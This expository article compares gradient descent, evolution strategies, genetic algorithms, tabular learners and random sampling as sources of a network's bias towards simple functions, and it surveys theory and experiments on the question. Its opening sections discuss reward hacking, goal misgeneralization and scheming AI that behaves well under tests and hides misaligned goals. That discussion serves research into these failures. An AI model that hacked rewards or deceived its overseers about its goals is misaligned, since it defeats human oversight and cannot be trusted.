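# Gradient descent, evolutionary search and what it means when an AI alignment finding appears under only one of them

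## What is being compared when a finding appears under one optimizer and not another?

Developers train almost all large neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a network's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) in the direction that most reduces its loss, a measure of error on the training data. In practice they use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates that direction from small batches of data. Other methods can solve the same tasks. Evolutionary search varies candidate solutions at random and keeps or weights the ones that score better, so it needs no derivatives. A tabular learner stores a separate entry for each situation. Two of these methods can reach the same training score but produce solutions that act quite differently on inputs that training didn't cover.

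Researchers have documented several ways that networks trained by gradient descent can do well in training for the wrong reason. A classifier may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but fails when conditions change. An agent may score well on a flawed reward without doing what its designers meant the reward to measure (reward hacking). In new conditions, it may competently pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training (goal misgeneralization). Suppose someone finds one of these failures in a network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), then solves the same task by evolutionary search or with a lookup table, and the failure does not appear. That difference would not by itself show that SGD has a particular bias towards the failure.

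Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) report in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that reinforcement learning on language models tends to hack the reward when nothing penalizes it, while evolution strategies, a kind of evolutionary search, keep the model's behaviour reasonable. They attribute this mainly to evolution strategies optimizing a whole distribution of solutions, which they say is harder to hack than a single one. They may be right, but changing the method often changes other things too, and a conclusion about SGD follows only if those other things stayed the same.

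Alignment researchers care about this because they mostly cannot check directly which goal a model has learned. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, says that even when the reward is perfectly specified, a model may pursue a correlated proxy instead of the intended objective. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) says that current systems are hard to interpret and that a system with misaligned goals may have incentives to deceive people about them. It also expects misgeneralization to narrow as training covers a broader range of environments.

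Scheming, the case that worries people most, means behaving well in training to gain power later for goals the developers did not intend. A schemer would also behave well on tests of its motives, so good behaviour is weak evidence that a model is not one. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) put the subjective probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed models that are trained with baseline methods and sophisticated enough to scheme. Because there is so little direct evidence, much of the argument rests on premises about what SGD tends to produce: that a very wide variety of goals would motivate scheming, or that such goals can be simpler and SGD selects for simplicity. A finding that holds for SGD but not for evolutionary search looks like evidence about those premises.

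### One step of each method

Write θ for the full list of parameters and L(θ) for the loss. A step of gradient descent computes the gradient ∇L(θ), which lists how steeply the loss changes with each parameter, and then sets

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where η is a small step size. Every parameter with a nonzero slope moves at once, in proportion to that slope. Where the loss is exactly flat, nothing moves.

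A genetic algorithm keeps a population of distinct candidates. In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) used a deliberately simple one to train networks of over four million parameters to play Atari games. It holds N parameter vectors, about a thousand in their runs. In each generation, it scores every vector and keeps the top T as parents. It then creates N − 1 offspring, each by picking a parent at random and adding Gaussian noise (θ′ = θ + σε). The Nth vector is an unmodified copy of the best one from the previous generation. Many genetic algorithms also combine pieces of two parents, but this one does not. Apart from the unmodified copy, the lowest-scoring parent can expect as many offspring as the highest-scoring one, however large the gap between their scores.

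Evolution strategies (ES) belong to the same family by name but work on a single parameter vector. In the version that Qiu and colleagues used, each iteration makes N noisy copies of the model, scores them, rescales the scores to mean zero and standard deviation one (call these Zₙ), and moves the original by a weighted sum of the noise:

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) Σ Zₙεₙ.

Each update moves the vector towards perturbations that scored above average and away from those that scored below average. Using only 30 perturbations per update was enough to fine-tune models with billions of parameters without backpropagation.

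ES may not count as an alternative to gradient descent. Such and colleagues class it as gradient-based because its weighted sum approximates a gradient, and they reserve "gradient-free" for the genetic algorithm. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) agree that ES follows a gradient but point out that it is the gradient of a different quantity. Ordinary gradient methods improve the reward f(θ) at one point. ES improves the average of f over perturbed parameters around θ, so it drifts towards regions where perturbation does little harm. The two behave alike when the noise is tiny. A result about ES with large noise may therefore not hold for ES with small noise, and neither result necessarily holds for a genetic algorithm.

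For the tabular case, Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule for Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. After the learner receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it sets

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′ and γ discounts the future. One entry changes and the rest of the table stays as it was, including the entries for states that closely resemble s. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with function approximation, for instance by a neural network, where an update for one state may shift the estimates for many others. That interference makes exact convergence difficult, but it can also speed up learning by improving the estimates for similar states.

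A table is a way of representing a function, not an alternative to SGD. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats it as a special case of linear function approximation, with one indicator feature per state that equals 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. If such a model is trained by gradient descent, a step on the squared error changes only the visited state's entry, because the gradient is zero for all the others. A tabular update does the same. Someone who replaces a network with a lookup table has therefore changed how an update affects neighbouring cases, but may have left the optimizer largely unchanged. If a failure disappears after that replacement, there is little reason to blame SGD.

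### Where a preference can come from

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning process prefer one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. Every learner that makes predictions on unseen inputs has some. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists architectures, optimizers, losses and regularizers among the places where researchers have looked for it. When comparing optimizers, it helps to sort the sources of inductive bias into the model class, the parameter–function map, the optimizer and the data.

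The model class is the set of functions the learner can express. For example, a single threshold unit cannot compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on", whatever the training method.

Within the model class, the parameter–function map assigns to each setting of the parameters the input–output function it computes. Many settings can compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others, so choosing parameters at random does not choose functions uniformly. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defined the map and sampled random parameters for a small network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions of seven binary inputs, and this network can express almost all of them. Extrapolating from the observed frequencies,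 the paper estimated that the probability of obtaining a given function varies over some 39 orders of magnitude. The high-probability functions all had low complexity.

The optimizer moves through parameter space from some starting point, and it may reach certain settings that fit the training data more often than their share of all such settings would predict. The loss function, weight decay and early stopping act through the optimizer, so they count as part of it here. The data rule out settings that don't fit, so a different training set leaves a different collection of settings for the other biases to act on.

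Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, give a notation that keeps these apart. Let P(f) be the probability that randomly drawn parameters compute the function f. Given a training set S, throw away every draw that does not fit. The functions that remain have probability

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. For a fixed training set, any difference between two surviving functions comes entirely from P(f). Let P_OPT(f|S) then be the probability that an actual optimizer, started from random parameters, ends at f. Any gap between P_OPT and P_B is the optimizer's own contribution, and how large it is in real networks is a matter for experiments that vary architecture and optimizer separately. If a researcher trains the same network on the same data by SGD and by a genetic algorithm, P_B is the same in both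 runs and the comparison isolates the optimizers. If the researcher swaps the network for a table, P_B itself changes.

### A unit with 27 settings

All of this can be checked by hand for a small unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above 0, and 0 otherwise. If each of the three parameters, w₁, w₂ and b, can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 settings.

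When b = −1, the sum is above zero only if both weights are 1 and both inputs are on, so one setting computes AND and the other eight compute "always 0". When b = 0, the four settings with no positive weight compute "always 0", and the other five each compute one of OR, x₁, x₂, "x₁ and not x₂" and "x₂ and not x₁". When b = 1, the four settings with no negative weight compute "always 1", and the other five each compute a further function. In total, 12 settings compute "always 0", 4 compute "always 1", and 11 each compute a different function. That makes 13 of the 16 possible Boolean functions of two inputs. No single threshold unit can compute two of the missing functions, "exactly one input is on" and its negation. The third, "not both", only requires more finely spaced parameter values.

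The training data require an output of 0 on both (0,0) and (1,0), which means b ≤ 0 and w₁ + b ≤ 0. All nine settings with b = −1 meet both conditions, as do the six with b = 0 and w₁ ≤ 0, so 15 settings fit the data. The data don't specify the outputs on (0,1) and (1,1), so there are four ways to complete the table.

| Function that fits | Output on (0,1) | Output on (1,1) | Settings of the unit | Share of settings | Share of table completions |
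|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 80% | 25% |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6.7% | 25% |
| x₂ and not x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6.7% | 25% |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.7% | 25% |

Guess and Check, a baseline that draws parameter settings at random until one fits the data, would return "always 0" four times in five. Filling the blank cells by coin toss would give that result only one time in four. The unit can express all four completions, so on these data the model class doesn't explain the difference, and neither procedure uses an optimizer. The probabilities differ because the first procedure samples parameter settings and the second samples functions, which gives them different priors.

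Neither number deserves much weight. A real tabular learner leaves cells it has never visited at their starting value instead of filling them at random, so if the programmer initialized the table with zeros, it returns "always 0" every time. The 80% depends partly on the grid and partly on the rule that a sum of exactly zero gives output 0. That rule is also why "always 0" has three times as many settings as "always 1".

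Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, study a threshold unit with n inputs and no threshold term b. Instead of using a grid, they draw the weights from any continuous distribution that is symmetric under changes of sign. They prove that t, the number of input patterns on which the unit outputs 1, is equally likely to take each value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies their signs. Each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns gives a different t, and all the patterns are equally likely. Since "always 0" is the only function with t = 0, it has probability 2⁻ⁿ, while the n expressible functions with t = 1 split the same probability between them. With seven inputs, "always 0" appears on average once in 128 draws, compared with once in 2¹²⁸ if all Boolean functions were equally likely. Adding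 a threshold term b with a large enough spread pushes the probability of "always 0" towards one half.

With two inputs, Gaussian weights and no b, the unit fits the training data above exactly when w₁ is negative. In half of those cases w₂ is also negative, and the unit computes "always 0". So that function's share is 50%, compared with 80% for the grid and 25% for the coin tosses.

The optimizer can override any of these figures. Suppose the grid unit starts at w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = 0, where it computes OR and so gets (1,0) wrong. The classic perceptron rule is equivalent to SGD with step size 1 on a loss that penalizes each wrong answer by how far the sum lies on the wrong side of zero. Both w₁ and b contributed to the error, so the rule lowers both by one, and the unit now computes "always 0". A mutation search that tries one-unit changes to a single parameter of the starting unit, until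 one fits, finds two that work. Lowering w₁ gives x₂ and lowering b gives AND, so the search never returns "always 0", even though the map and the data are the same in both runs. If both methods start at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 and b = 0 instead, they both reach "always 0". A single starting point can therefore make two optimizers look more different, or more alike, than they are on average.

Changing the data can remove the disagreement between the two ways of counting. If the data require output 0 on (0,0) and output 1 on (1,1), only four of the 27 settings fit, and they compute AND, OR, x₁ and x₂, one setting each. Each of the four ways to complete the table therefore has a 25% share, whether one counts settings or functions.

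### Simple functions and shortcuts

This last training set also shows that a preference for simplicity is different from the use of shortcuts. Suppose the designers want the unit to copy x₁, and x₂ happens to agree with it in training. A unit that copies x₂ has then learned a shortcut. But the two functions are equally simple on any measure that treats the inputs alike, so even the strongest preference for simplicity would not favor one over the other. Had the designers wanted x₂, the same unit would have been correct. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the designers' intention and on conditions outside training, so it can't be determined by inspecting the learned function alone.

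Simplicity bias is a preference for functions that are simple by a stated measure, and different measures can rank the same functions differently. Mingard and colleagues, in the paper on threshold units, use two. Entropy is low when a function gives nearly the same output everywhere. Boolean complexity counts the connectives in the shortest formula for the function. Copying x₂ needs no connective and AND needs one, so copying is simpler by Boolean complexity. AND is simpler by entropy, because it outputs 1 on a quarter of the inputs (0.81 bits), while x₂ outputs 1 on half of them (1 bit, the maximum). If the designers wanted AND, a unit that copies x₂ uses a shortcut that is simpler than the intended function by Boolean complexity but more complex by entropy. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several measures on their seven-input network and found that the measures all correlate but differ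 in which regularities they capture.

In practice, shortcut learning and the simplicity bias often occur together. Teney and colleagues describe shortcut learning as a side effect of the simplicity bias when the training data contain features of different complexity. Their test uses collages that each pair a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset with a small photograph from CIFAR-10. In training, both halves predict the label. A standard network with ReLU activations (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) relied on the digit and scored no better than chance, 10%, on a test set where only the photograph was informative. Other activation functions, learned for the purpose, shifted the reliance towards either half, although with enough training the networks returned to relying mainly on the simpler features.

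In the collages' second test set, the digit stays informative and the photograph is random, so relying on the digit is not a fault. The digit is equally simple in both test sets. Counting how often networks trained by two optimizers fail because of a shortcut therefore does not measure how much either optimizer favours simple functions. Measuring that preference requires choosing a measure of simplicity and applying it to the functions the networks learned. Teney and colleagues use total variation, which adds up how much a network's output rises and falls along straight paths between training examples. On one of their image datasets, networks with different activation functions reached different accuracies at the same total variation, so even this measure did not account for all of the inductive bias.

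## Does a network's preference for simple functions come from its architecture or from gradient descent?

In an untrained network, no optimizer has changed the weights. If networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, that tendency can only come from the architecture and the distribution of the weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues found such a tendency in their seven-input network. Mingard and colleagues add that, in that work, the exact distribution of the weights made little difference, at least with ReLU activations, and that any measure that approximates the length of the shortest program for a function seemed to track how often the function came up.

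### Which components make random networks simple

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, an earlier paper by the lead author of the collage experiments, tested which components of a network are responsible. They drew random weights, computed the network's output at every point of a regular grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the result. One of their measures splits the function into waves and takes the average frequency,

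C = Σ k·f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k),

where f̃(k) is the size of the component with frequency k. A function made only of the slowest wave scores 1, and one spread evenly over frequencies 1 to 9 scores 5. They also used the average order in a polynomial decomposition and the compressibility of the list of outputs. The three measures agreed closely.

With ReLU activations, almost every random network computed a simple function, whatever its depth and however large its weights. ReLU networks can also compute complex functions, but this requires precisely adjusted weights that random draws are unlikely to produce. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, pushed networks with any activation towards the lowest levels of complexity. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network,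 removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity, and changing the network's width had no effect.

Since the preference depends on the network's components, a designer can remove it. Teney and colleagues built a network whose parameters are the strengths and phases of sine waves with fixed frequencies. When the parameters are random, the network's functions are spread evenly over all the frequencies and look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network like any other, but they found it practically useless and attributed this to its lack of preference for any level of complexity. If gradient descent gave every network it trained a strong preference for low frequencies, it should have made this one useful.

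The architecture's preference also carried over to trained networks, where it sometimes hurt generalization. In one task, the input was a list of integers and the label depended on their sum modulo M, with M set to 10, 7 or 4. Smaller values of M make the correct function alternate faster. A ReLU network trained by gradient descent generalized only for M = 10. For the smaller values, it could reach perfect training accuracy but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions after Teney and colleagues tuned a multiplier placed before each activation, which shifts the network's preferred complexity. The same multiplier changed how much networks relied on a shortcut. In another test, they started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex function, in an architecture that favours simple ones. Training did not end at complex functions, so a complex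 starting point was not enough to overcome the architecture.

Language models appear to get a similar preference for simplicity from their architecture. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from GPT-2 networks with random weights and found them relatively compressible. Replacing the usual activation function with ReLU made the sequences more compressible, and replacing it with tanh or sine made them less so. However, most of the experiments used small networks and datasets, and Teney and colleagues say their results do not invalidate earlier work on gradient descent's own biases. Gradient descent can still reach complex functions even when most parameter settings produce simple ones.

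### How closely SGD matches random sampling

A random network usually doesn't fit the training data, so its simplicity doesn't show what trained networks look like. The relevant comparison is between P_B(f|S), the probability that a randomly sampled network computes the function f given that it fits the training set S, and P_SGD(f|S), the probability that training on S with SGD produces f. Mingard and colleagues estimated both for a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. They trained it on 10,000 images and identified each function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, so about 10³⁰ functions fit the training data.

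To estimate P_SGD, they trained the network from a million random starting points and stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors. They counted how often each labelling of the test images came up. They could not estimate P_B this way, because random weights would essentially never fit 10,000 images. Instead they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that exactly matches the one produced by random weights when the network's layers are infinitely wide.

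The two estimates were close. The same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability under both methods. Their probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average labelling has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. Mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. If all labellings had been equally likely, it would have been about 50%. The more probable labellings were also simpler by a measure that counts how many inputs lie close to another input with a different output.

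Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews and for four variants of SGD. Training choices had smaller effects. With the variant Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 images increased the error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and then quadrupling the learning rate reduced it to 2.14%. They therefore distinguish why large networks generalize at all, which they attribute mostly to the parameter–function map, from how tuning improves a network that already generalizes.

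The optimizer may still matter despite this result. The agreement may be less surprising than 10³⁰ possible functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues observed that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so much of the match could come from both methods finding the same images hard. The comparison also identified functions only by their predictions on 100 ordinary test images, so two networks that agree on those images count as one function even if only one of them would fail when a shortcut stopped working. All the optimizers in the comparison followed gradients. Peleg and Hein (2024) say in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the estimate of P_B does not apply to practical networks because it relied on infinite width.

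Mingard and colleagues also report that SGD and random sampling no longer matched closely when 20% of the training labels were randomized. Mean test error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.80% for random sampling. The labellings that both methods found covered 99.3% of the random sampler's probability but only 24.3% of SGD's, so SGD mostly ended at functions that random sampling did not return. They attribute this to the weaker preference in P_B once the labels are noisy. When the volumes of different functions vary less, other features of the optimizer have more influence on where it ends up.

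### The Guess and Check dispute

Guess and Check draws actual weights, so it doesn't need the infinite-width approximation. But it has to draw so many networks that it is only practical for tiny training sets. Guessing n binary labels by coin toss gets them all right with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about 1 in 65,000 for 16 examples and 1 in 4 billion for 32. The number of random networks needed to find one that fits also grows exponentially with the number of examples.

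*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) compared networks found by Guess and Check with SGD-trained networks that had a similar loss, after correcting for the size of the weights, and reported similar test accuracy. It concluded that the architecture explains most of generalization and that SGD's bias is secondary. This conclusion draws on the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the parameter settings that fit the data, those that generalize fill much more of the space than those that do not. Teney and colleagues later found that the result still held when they changed the loss function, but not when they replaced the standard network with their own sine-wave network. So even if the result is right, it applies only to particular architectures.

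Peleg and Hein argued that the experiment had put SGD at a disadvantage. Multiplying all the weights in one layer of a ReLU network by a positive number γ (ignoring bias terms) multiplies its output by γ and leaves every classification unchanged. Guess and Check uses only the classifications, so the scale of the weights does not affect it. SGD follows the gradient of the loss, which does depend on scale. For a training example that the network classifies correctly with a score of z, the usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and its slope has size 1/(1 + eᶻ). At z = 1 that is 0.27, and at z = 20 it is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each initial weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which gave large scores, so SGD barely changed the weights once it had classified the training images correctly.

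To test this, Peleg and Hein used each method to produce 2,000 LeNets, which are small convolutional networks, that fit 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initialization, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess and Check. With a standard initialization, which scales each layer's weights according to the layer's size, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while Guess and Check's stayed about the same.

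These results can support either side, depending on the measure. Chance is close to 50%, so random sampling achieves about 70% of SGD's improvement over chance. Yet SGD removes nearly four-fifths of the errors that random sampling leaves. Under the volume hypothesis, settings that generalize "well" dominate among those that fit the training data, but the hypothesis doesn't specify how well, so random sampling's 82.8% accuracy may or may not qualify. The experiment does rule out the possibility that SGD merely picks a typical setting from those that fit. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already classified all the training images correctly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases, and they ended up much like networks that SGD had trained from scratch. The functions that SGD prefers must therefore occupy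 a small part of the volume of settings that fit the training data.

Sixteen is far fewer than the 10,000 images Mingard and colleagues used when they found that the two methods made almost equally few errors. They also found that the match between SGD and their approximate random sampler became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. The gap that Peleg and Hein measured may therefore shrink with more data, but nobody can check that by direct sampling.

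Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network, using LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Widening the layers improved SGD's test accuracy in every case they report, but barely changed Guess and Check's accuracy or the probability that a random network fit the data. This agrees with *Neural Redshift*, where width did not change the complexity of the functions that random networks compute. Since the volume of settings that fit the data looks the same at every width, the benefit of width comes from SGD.

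Chiang and colleagues had reported that Guess and Check also benefits from width. They compared networks within bands of a normalized loss, dividing each network's output by the product of the sizes of its weight matrices. Peleg and Hein object that this product relates only loosely to the function the network computes, so it can mislead when widths differ. They divided by the steepest slope of the output over the training and test images instead:

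ρ̃(x) = g(x) / max ‖∇g(z)‖,

where g(x) is the difference between the network's scores for the two classes and the maximum runs over all the images z. With this correction, Guess and Check's accuracy within a band fell with width instead of rising. The choice of normalization reversed the finding, so Peleg and Hein rest their main conclusions on average accuracy, which needs no normalization.

Adding layers had a different effect from adding width. Guess and Check got worse as networks deepened, and SGD either got worse or stayed the same. Deeper random networks also fit the training data less often, which Peleg and Hein take as a sign that they compute more complex functions. They attribute the decline to the architecture because it affects both methods, though SGD could compensate for it in LeNet on easy pairs such as 0 and 7. This explanation is slightly at odds with *Neural Redshift*,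 which found that depth did not make random ReLU networks more complex, although most of its measurements used two-dimensional inputs instead of images. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well when data are plentiful.

Peleg and Hein also trained the narrowest network on 400 images and found that it generalized much better than it had with only a few. Weights that generalize well therefore exist in the narrow network, but SGD does not find them from a small training set. They ask whether a different optimizer could. If so, some of the apparent need for large networks would be due to SGD.

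### When random networks provably fail, and when they succeed

Experiments with 16 images cannot show what happens as networks grow without limit. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove results about this for matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network. The learner must recover an unknown matrix W* from fewer measurements than the matrix has entries. Each measurement is a weighted sum of those entries. The matrix has low rank, meaning that its rows are all combinations of a few patterns, and this is what makes recovery possible. The learner represents its guess as a product of d weight matrices,

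W = W_d σ(W_{d−1} σ(… σ(W₁))),

where σ is the activation and the inner matrices have width k.

Their first theorem is that Guess and Check does no better than chance in the limit of large width. The probability that a random network generalizes, given that it fits the training data to within a fixed tolerance, converges to the probability that it generalizes without that condition. The theorem requires an activation with σ(−a) = −σ(a), such as tanh or the identity, and independent, symmetrically distributed weights scaled to the width. With Gaussian weights, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the width.

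A 2 × 2 matrix shows why. Suppose the top row is 1, 2 and the lower left entry is 2. If the matrix has rank one, the missing entry must be 4, because the second row has to be twice the first. But as the network gets wider, the entries of a randomly drawn W become independent Gaussian variables. So among the draws whose three known entries are close to 1, 2 and 2, the fourth is still a random number centred on zero.

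Gradient descent avoids this in at least one case. Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier theorem showing that in a depth-two network with no activation, gradient descent from small initial weights recovers the matrix with high probability, however wide the network is. The theorem requires measurements that roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, and measuring single entries does not meet that condition. Together, the two theorems prove that there is a case where a network needs gradient descent, or something that shares its bias, to generalize.

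Alexander and colleagues prove the opposite result for depth: the probability that Guess and Check fails to generalize falls in proportion to 1/d. Multiplying many random Gaussian matrices together gives a product that is close to rank one, so a deep factorization favors low-rank matrices before training. The theorem holds only under strict conditions: there is no activation, the true matrix has rank one and norm one, the measurements preserve size as before, and the random weights are rescaled so that their product has norm one. Here the architecture's preference matches the target exactly, which may be why depth helps in this theorem but hurt Guess and Check in Peleg and Hein's image experiments.

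Alexander and colleagues checked both theorems on 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements and found the expected patterns, including with leaky ReLU, an activation the theorems do not cover. They could not test ordinary ReLU because it set so many entries to zero that Guess and Check needed too many draws. They also point out that the width theorem holds the training tolerance fixed, which leaves open whether a tight enough tolerance at each width would restore good generalization.

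Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give random sampling a much better result for ReLU networks. They consider a network of width W and depth D with weights between −M and M, and draw uniformly from all the settings that fit n training examples to within a small tolerance. If a smaller network of width w and depth d closely matches the true function, the error rate of the random network is, with high probability, at most about

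wdWD / n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Error here means the probability of missing the true value on a new input by more than the tolerance.

The proof counts the ways the small network fits inside the large one. In each layer, w of the W units copy the small network, and the other W − w units have biases so negative that their ReLU activations output zero. The weights applied to those units' outputs can then take any value without changing the result. Only about wWD of the large network's roughly W²D weights have to stay within narrow ranges. The settings that reproduce the small network therefore fill at least a fraction q^(−wWD) of the parameter space, where q reflects how narrow the ranges are.

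A setting of the weights that errs on a fraction t of inputs fits all n examples with probability (1 − t)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−tn). As n grows, the number of settings with large errors that still fit every example falls exponentially, while the copies of the small network all remain. The copies outnumber these settings once tn exceeds about wWD log q. Dividing by n gives the bound, which includes the factor d because log q can grow in proportion to the small network's depth. For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 5 and d = 2, the product wdWD is 100,000, whereas the large network has about 10 million weights.

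This is the volume hypothesis in a provable form, and it relies heavily on the assumption that a small network matches the target. Noisy labels weaken the guarantee considerably. If a fraction ε of the labels is corrupt, Madhow and Wang's bound on the error levels off at about Wε for a network W units wide. At a width of 1,000, the bound reaches 1 when one label in a thousand is wrong, and it then guarantees nothing. Real networks may still do better than the bound.

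The two theorems about random wide networks do not conflict, although the networks fail in one and succeed in the other, because the theorems assume different activations and weight distributions. Madhow and Wang's argument depends on units that ReLU can silence. Alexander and colleagues' width theorem uses an activation with σ(−a) = −σ(a), which cannot be flat at zero on one side and active on the other, so Madhow and Wang's construction is unavailable there. Leaky ReLU also lets negative signals through, at reduced strength, which fits with Guess and Check getting worse with width in the experiment that used it.

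The two results also take different limits. Alexander and colleagues' width theorem keeps the number of measurements fixed while the width grows, but Madhow and Wang's guarantee is useful when the data grow faster than the network. If n stays fixed in their bound and W grows, wdWD/n eventually passes 1 and the bound no longer rules out performance at chance. A rising upper bound does not mean that performance falls, and in Peleg and Hein's small ReLU experiments performance stayed level.

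With enough clean data, the choice among fitting solutions can disappear altogether. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, consider networks with smooth activations such as tanh or sigmoid, learning a function that the network can represent exactly from noiseless examples. They prove that a random fitting setting has exactly zero error, with probability one, once the number of examples reaches

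dim Θ − dim Θ̄ + 1,

where Θ is the whole parameter space and Θ̄ is the set of settings that compute the true function. Roughly speaking, each new example removes at least one dimension from the wrong solutions, until they have fewer dimensions than the right ones and a random draw misses them. When only one setting is right, as in ordinary linear regression, the threshold is one more than the number of parameters. Larger networks often have many more ways of computing the same function, so the threshold need not grow with them. Beyond it, two optimizers could still differ in principle, but only if one of them sought out a set of wrong solutions that random sampling would never hit.

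### What gradient descent adds

Below such a threshold, theory gives some idea of what gradient descent contributes. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) collects the main findings. Gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights under a squared loss and large margins under the logistic loss used for classification, and in linear networks it tends towards low-rank solutions.

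A margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Suppose a classifier has to separate one training point at −1 from another at +1 by placing a threshold on the line. Any threshold between them fits, and Guess and Check may return one very close to either point. Gradient descent on the logistic loss keeps adjusting the weights after both points are on the correct side, because moving their scores further from zero always lowers the loss a little. As the weights grow, the threshold settles at 0, where the margin is largest. This preference for large margins acts mostly after the network has fitted the data. Chiang and colleagues' version of SGD had almost stopped by then, which also explains how a bad initialization could hide the effect.

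Peleg and Hein's measurements fit this account. As their networks widened, SGD's normalized loss fell substantially, which indicates larger margins, and its test accuracy rose. Guess and Check's normalized loss fell only slightly. But larger margins probably don't explain all of SGD's advantage in accuracy. When they stopped SGD after one pass through the data, its normalized losses were about the same as Guess and Check's, yet its networks were still more accurate than random ones with equal normalized loss.

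In Alexander and colleagues' width theorem, random wide factorizations have no preference for low-rank matrices, so if gradient descent recovers one, the preference must come from gradient descent. In a deep factorization, the architecture already provides the preference, and gradient descent adds little. The same preference can therefore come from the optimizer in one network and the architecture in another, so a finding about SGD in a shallow network may not apply to a deep one.

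Large margins and low rank are forms of simplicity, but they differ from the low frequency that Teney and colleagues measured in random networks. Most of the proofs concern linear models or networks much simpler than those used in practice. Alexander and colleagues note that even for matrix factorization, they had only one formal guarantee for gradient descent with realistic steps and initialization.

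### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Researchers can deliberately produce networks that fit the training data but generalize badly, which they call poisoned networks. *Understanding Generalization Through Visualizations* (Huang et al., 2020) proposed that these solutions may take up less volume in weight space than ones that generalize well, which would explain why ordinary training seldom ends at them.

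Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, developed an efficient way to estimate that volume. They start from a trained network and estimate the probability that random weights would land in the surrounding region where the network behaves nearly the same. Poisoned networks had smaller local volumes than normally trained ones, and networks that overfit had smaller volumes than those that generalized. The estimates also fell during training, so SGD was moving into regions that random sampling was less and less likely to hit.

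This supports only a weaker form of the volume hypothesis. Scherlis and Belrose say only that their estimate seems to correlate with the true local volume, and they suggest a slower method that could check it. Local volume also leaves out distant settings that compute the same function, which the volume hypothesis includes. The volume around a solution is also different from the volume of starting points that lead to it. The latter corresponds almost exactly to the probability that SGD produces a given behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose propose estimating this second volume too, and comparing the two would measure SGD's own contribution for individual behaviours instead of for average accuracy.

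### What another optimizer on the same network should share

A network's parameter–function map is the same whichever optimizer trains it. If a function occupies a tiny part of the parameter space, a search will rarely reach it unless the loss or the updates steer it there. An evolutionary search on a ReLU network should therefore show much of the same preference for low-frequency functions. Peleg and Hein's deeper networks had difficulty with small training sets under both random sampling and SGD, so evolutionary search on such networks should have the same difficulty.

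There is less reason to expect evolutionary search to share the advantages that SGD had over random sampling. SGD's larger margins, its improvement with width and its recovery of low-rank matrices in wide, shallow factorizations all depend on how it moves among parameter settings that already fit the training data or nearly do. Another optimizer would share these advantages only if something made it move the same way. The two methods are also likely to differ more when labels are noisy or data is scarce, because the map from parameters to functions then favours good solutions less strongly.

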